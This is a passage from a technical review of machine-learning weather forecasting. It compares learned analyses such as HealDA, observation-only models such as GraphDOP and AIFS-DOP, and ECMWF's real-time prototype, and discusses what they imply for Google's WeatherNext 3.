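Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, object to this practice and show how much it can affect scores. The same one-day ENS forecasts of temperature at two metres have a CRPS of 0.41 degrees against ERA5 and 0.30 against ECMWF's own analysis, which is 27% lower. By day five the difference is about 10%. They estimate that the choice of reference can shift a system's apparent skill by a day, which is more than enough to reverse Huracan's lead over the hybrid.

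### HealDA and the cost of a learned start

HealDA provides the cleanest test of whether a network can replace the analysis, because Gupta and colleagues trained it separately from any forecast model. They could then change only the starting state of existing AI forecast models and measure how much worse the forecasts became.

HealDA uses about 10 million values from a 24-hour window that ends three hours after the time of the analysis. They come from microwave sounders, radio occultation, stations, buoys, balloons, aircraft and satellite-derived winds. HealDA does not use an earlier forecast as a first guess. It runs in less than a second on one AI chip, whereas ECMWF's ensemble of assimilations takes about an hour on about 1,800 computing nodes.

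The researchers started three models from HealDA and from ERA5 on 128 dates in 2022. They reduced ERA5 to the same 1-degree grid and chose start times when both had observations up to the same cut-off.

| Forecast model | Lead time lost by starting from HealDA |
|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 (NVIDIA) | Up to 12 to 18 hours |
| Aurora (Microsoft) | About 12 hours |
| FengWu | About 18 to 24 hours |

A loss of 18 hours means a three-day forecast started from HealDA is about as good as a forecast of three days and 18 hours started from ERA5. FourCastNet 3 started from HealDA also trailed ENS by somewhat less than a day.

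The size of the loss fits a simple model of error growth. While forecast errors are small, they roughly double every day:

error after *t* hours = starting error × 2^(*t*/24)

If one starting state has *r* times the error of another, its forecasts are behind by 24 × log₂(*r*) hours. A starting error 1.5 times as large puts them 14 hours behind, and one twice as large puts them 24 hours behind. HealDA's error for the 500-hectopascal surface is about twice the difference between the HRES analysis and ERA5, and its errors in upper-level wind and temperature are 50 to 100% larger than that difference. Errors grew at about the same rate from either start, so the forecast models worked well with the unfamiliar starting states. The lag comes almost entirely from the larger error in the starting state.

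ERA5 is also the reference in this test, so its starting error is zero by definition. This exaggerates the gap in the first hours, but it can't easily explain a gap that lasts for days.

Gupta and colleagues trace the problem to overfitting. HealDA did much better on the large-scale weather patterns of a year it had trained on than on those of 2022. Twenty years of training data contain only 7,300 days, and large-scale patterns change slowly, so the data provide few independent examples. A forecast model has an easier task because the important influences travel about 1,000 kilometres in six hours, so every region of the globe provides a nearly separate example. Huracan has the same weakness as HealDA and scored far better in 2017, a training year, than in 2024.

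The 2022 data also provided an accidental test of losing instruments, because some microwave sounders were missing for weeks at a time, probably through faults in preparing the dataset. HealDA's errors rose by about 5 to 10% for most variables, and the errors in geopotential fluctuated more. That is a fairly small increase for a system that uses no information from outside its 24-hour window. Conventional assimilation should degrade less, because its first guess still contains information from before the outage.

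Gupta and colleagues also compared the 500-hectopascal height errors of several systems, given here in metres:

| System | Test period | Error at the start | Error after five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | 2022 | 3 | 29 |
| HealDA with FourCastNet 3 | 2022 | 5 | 33 |
| Aardvark Weather | 2018 | 6 | 46 |
| FuXi Weather | 2023 to 2024 | 8 | 40 |
| XiChen | 2023 | 10 | 50 |

The last two are other systems that learn to produce an analysis. The table is good evidence that ECMWF's starting states were still better than the learned ones, but weak evidence for how the other systems rank, because the years and grids differ and the researchers read the scores of the last three systems off published charts. The five-day column also compares ensemble averages for the first two systems with single forecasts for the others, and averaging lowers this kind of error.

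### Forecasting observations from observations

GraphDOP works in three steps:

1. An encoder attaches each observation from a 12-hour window to the nearest point of a mesh with about 40,000 points, and turns everything into one internal description of the atmosphere.
2. A processor moves that description forward through the next 12 hours.
3. A decoder predicts what each instrument will measure at given places and times.

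Training compares the predictions with the real measurements. For longer forecasts, the model feeds its predicted observations back in as input.

This can produce a usable weather forecast even though the network is given no description of the atmosphere between observations. A microwave sounder's reading over Ireland tomorrow depends on how warm the air there will be, so the network can predict the reading well only if it represents that temperature internally in some form. It also learns how different measurements are related. Balloons measure the wind 12 kilometres up at only a few places around the Pacific, yet GraphDOP can predict that wind for the whole ocean, including realistic jet streams.

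*AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer version of GraphDOP with ECMWF's physics-based model for June 2022, checking both against observations at equal resolution. Over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, GraphDOP's forecasts of temperature at two metres started with a typical error of 1.8 degrees, against 2.4 for the physics-based model, and remained more accurate until day four. Its forecasts of wind at 10 metres were more accurate out to day ten.

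Higher in the atmosphere, GraphDOP and the physics-based model were about equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the physics-based model was more accurate. GraphDOP's forecasts were worse in winter, which the researchers attributed partly to a lack of snow observations.

Part of the surface gain probably comes from training on station readings, as with WeatherNext 3's station output, and a statistical correction would reduce it. ECMWF's model also normally runs on a much finer grid than the one in this comparison. The upper-air result is the better measure of whether a network can work without the analysis, and GraphDOP's errors grew too fast there.

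ECMWF has since tried a simpler design, AIFS-DOP. It puts the observations on a regular grid, marks the empty cells as missing, and trains a version of ECMWF's AI forecasting system on the gridded data. In April 2026, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues reported in their slides, *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*, that the design looked promising for controlling error growth, even though gridding had greatly reduced the number of observations.

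ECMWF then used AIFS-DOP to reconstruct the weather from 1981 to 2022 from observations alone, which took one working day. ECMWF's *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis* compares the reconstruction with observations that were not used to train AIFS-DOP or produce ERA5. The reconstruction's errors in upper-level winds were close to those of ERA5 at the same resolution. For some surface variables, its quality was between that of ERA5 and that of ERA5's predecessor, ERA-Interim.

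The reconstruction also had faults. Its air was too humid in very dry regions, such as the poles and the stratosphere, and small-scale motion was too weak. Hurricanes were also too weak, as expected with grid points 112 kilometres apart.

### ECMWF's real-time prototype

On 3 November 2026, ECMWF described a version of AI-DOP that runs daily on live data. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) says the prototype can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest observations arriving. In April, the figure was 10 minutes after the observation cut-off.

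The model processes the last 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows. For a forecast from 12 UTC on Tuesday, the first window starts at 06 UTC on Monday. The model estimates the full state in each window, then combines that estimate with new observations in the next. *Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models on windows* (2026) calls these steps "warm-up" cycles, although it gives the total window as two days. The cycles serve much the same purpose as the first guess in conventional assimilation, but use a neural network instead of a physics-based model.

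ECMWF runs two versions side by side, one with grid points about 100 kilometres apart and the other with grid points about 30 kilometres apart. The finer grid matches that of ECMWF's operational AI model. Since the observation processing runs in ten-minute cycles, ECMWF sees no fundamental obstacle to new forecasts every hour or half-hour.

The prototype and WeatherNext 3 use almost opposite sets of live observations:

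| Source of information | ECMWF prototype | WeatherNext 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave and infrared sounders | Direct input | Only through the analysis |
| Geostationary images | Only as winds derived from moving clouds and vapour | Direct input |
| Radar measurements of wind over the sea | Direct input | Only through the analysis |
| Balloons and aircraft | Direct input | Only through the analysis |
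| Live station readings | Direct input | Only through the analysis |

The sounders measure temperature and humidity at many heights, but each satellite passes over a given place only about twice a day. ECMWF chose the instruments that matter most for forecasts several days ahead. Google could rely on the analysis for the information from those instruments and add geostationary images, which show how clouds have changed in the past hour.

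ECMWF uses no analysis to start the prototype's forecasts and no reanalysis to train the model, but some physics-based information probably still gets in through the cloud-tracking winds it includes. The first version of GraphDOP left these winds out because producers typically use a physics-based forecast to decide how high each tracked cloud is.

In live operation, according to Boucher and colleagues' slides, the developers must also decide where to forecast observations, because nobody knows exactly where the next ones will be. ECMWF's operational AI model still depends on the conventional analysis, and ECMWF treats AI-DOP as longer-term research.

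### The argument over dropping the analysis

One argument for keeping analyses is that a physics-based model fills the gaps between observations using relationships that hold everywhere, such as the balance between wind and pressure. A network has to learn those relationships from limited data. HealDA is the strongest evidence that this matters, because its errors are largest where no instrument measures the quantity directly. It does fairly well on temperature, which microwave sounders constrain well, but worse on the height of pressure surfaces, which it has to infer from temperature and the wind-pressure balance.

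Supporters of observation-only models can answer that networks learn physical balance. ECMWF checked whether the winds in the AIFS-DOP reconstruction matched the pressure pattern, including how the effect of the Earth's rotation varies with latitude. It found many of the expected relationships, though nobody had built them in. This weakens the argument that a network can't produce a physically consistent state. It doesn't show that the state is accurate enough, and GraphDOP's faster error growth suggests that in 2022 it wasn't.

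The case against analyses is that they delay and distort the data. Boucher and colleagues point to simplified calculations of what a satellite should measure, poor estimates of uncertainty, and the large volume of data. According to their slides, ERA5 uses less than 5% of available observations. *DAWP* (2025), which describes a system that forecasts satellite observations from earlier ones, adds that assimilation loses information when it moves observations onto a regular grid.

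Weather analyses discard a lot of the information in observations, but for now, so do several of the systems that work without them. Aardvark keeps only the latest satellite observation in each 1-degree cell, Huracan averages station readings that share a cell, and AIFS-DOP works from gridded observations. The first GraphDOP kept observations at their original positions but randomly dropped a quarter of the satellite data and half of the conventional data during training to limit overfitting.

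The ECMWF slides cite an estimate by the meteorologist George Craig that better models could add one to two days of useful forecast, and better starting states four to five. If that is right, there is more to gain from improving the starting state, but the estimate applies to any method of doing so, including better conventional assimilation.

Systems trained on ERA5 are also limited because they learn to copy the analysis they are supposed to replace. Gupta and colleagues accept that HealDA can't be expected to do much better than ERA5 without some added information. Predicting observations directly avoids this limit, which is the best reason to pursue it, but the training problem is harder and has no complete target. If conventional analyses were no longer made, there would be no new training data for Aardvark, Huracan and HealDA. ECMWF says that ERA5 and its successor will continue to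 supply the training data for leading AI models.

### What the experiments imply for WeatherNext 3

HealDA allows a rough estimate of what Google would gain or lose by replacing the analysis with a learned one today. For FourCastNet 3, a HealDA state is about as good a starting point as a 12- to 18-hour forecast from a conventional analysis. HealDA also needs observations from three hours after the state's nominal time, so the state is at least three hours old when ready. Starting from it is therefore, in effect, like starting from a conventional analysis 15 to 21 hours old, while ECMWF's newest available analysis is between 5 hours 40 minutes and 11 hours 40 minutes old.

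On these figures, even an analysis that is about to be replaced is a better starting point than a new learned state for the upper-air variables that drive the medium-range forecast. A system that used more instruments than HealDA might narrow the gap, and there is a hint of this in Huracan's results, but the gap would have to shrink by several hours before the learned state's speed made up for the rest.

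New observations help much more with forecasts of cloud and rain over the first few hours, which is where WeatherNext 3 uses them. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) comes close to testing the combination of satellite observations and weather analyses. It trained two versions of the same basic network to forecast images from the American GOES-East satellite up to six hours ahead. One version received only past images. The other also received the large-scale weather from an existing global forecast, and it did better.

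That result supports keeping physics-based data even for a task where fresh images should be most useful. Agrawal and colleagues' rain model also performed worse when they removed HRES data.

Google could also extend the mixed design by giving WeatherNext 3 live microwave soundings and station readings alongside the analysis, since HealDA, Huracan and the ECMWF prototype all show that networks can use them. Boucher and colleagues also see learning from observations "alongside reanalysis" as an option for AI-DOP, so the two lines of research may well converge.

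No published result shows how far WeatherNext 3 is ahead of any of these systems. Huracan's test is the most comparable, because it also covers 2024 and compares forecasts with ENS using the CRPS. But it uses 100 start dates instead of 732, a 1-degree grid, and its own smoothed analysis as the reference. Using a different reference changed the one-day ENS temperature score by 27%, while WeatherNext 3's medium-range lead over WeatherNext 2 is about 5%. GraphDOP's published comparison covers a single summer month, and Aardvark's covers 2018.

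The November prototype makes a direct comparison much easier, because it and WeatherNext 3 both now run every day and ECMWF archives the prototype's forecasts. Scoring the two over the same months against observations from weather balloons and stations that neither had trained on would avoid having to choose an analysis as the reference. Counting lead time from each forecast's release would also account for the prototype's speed.
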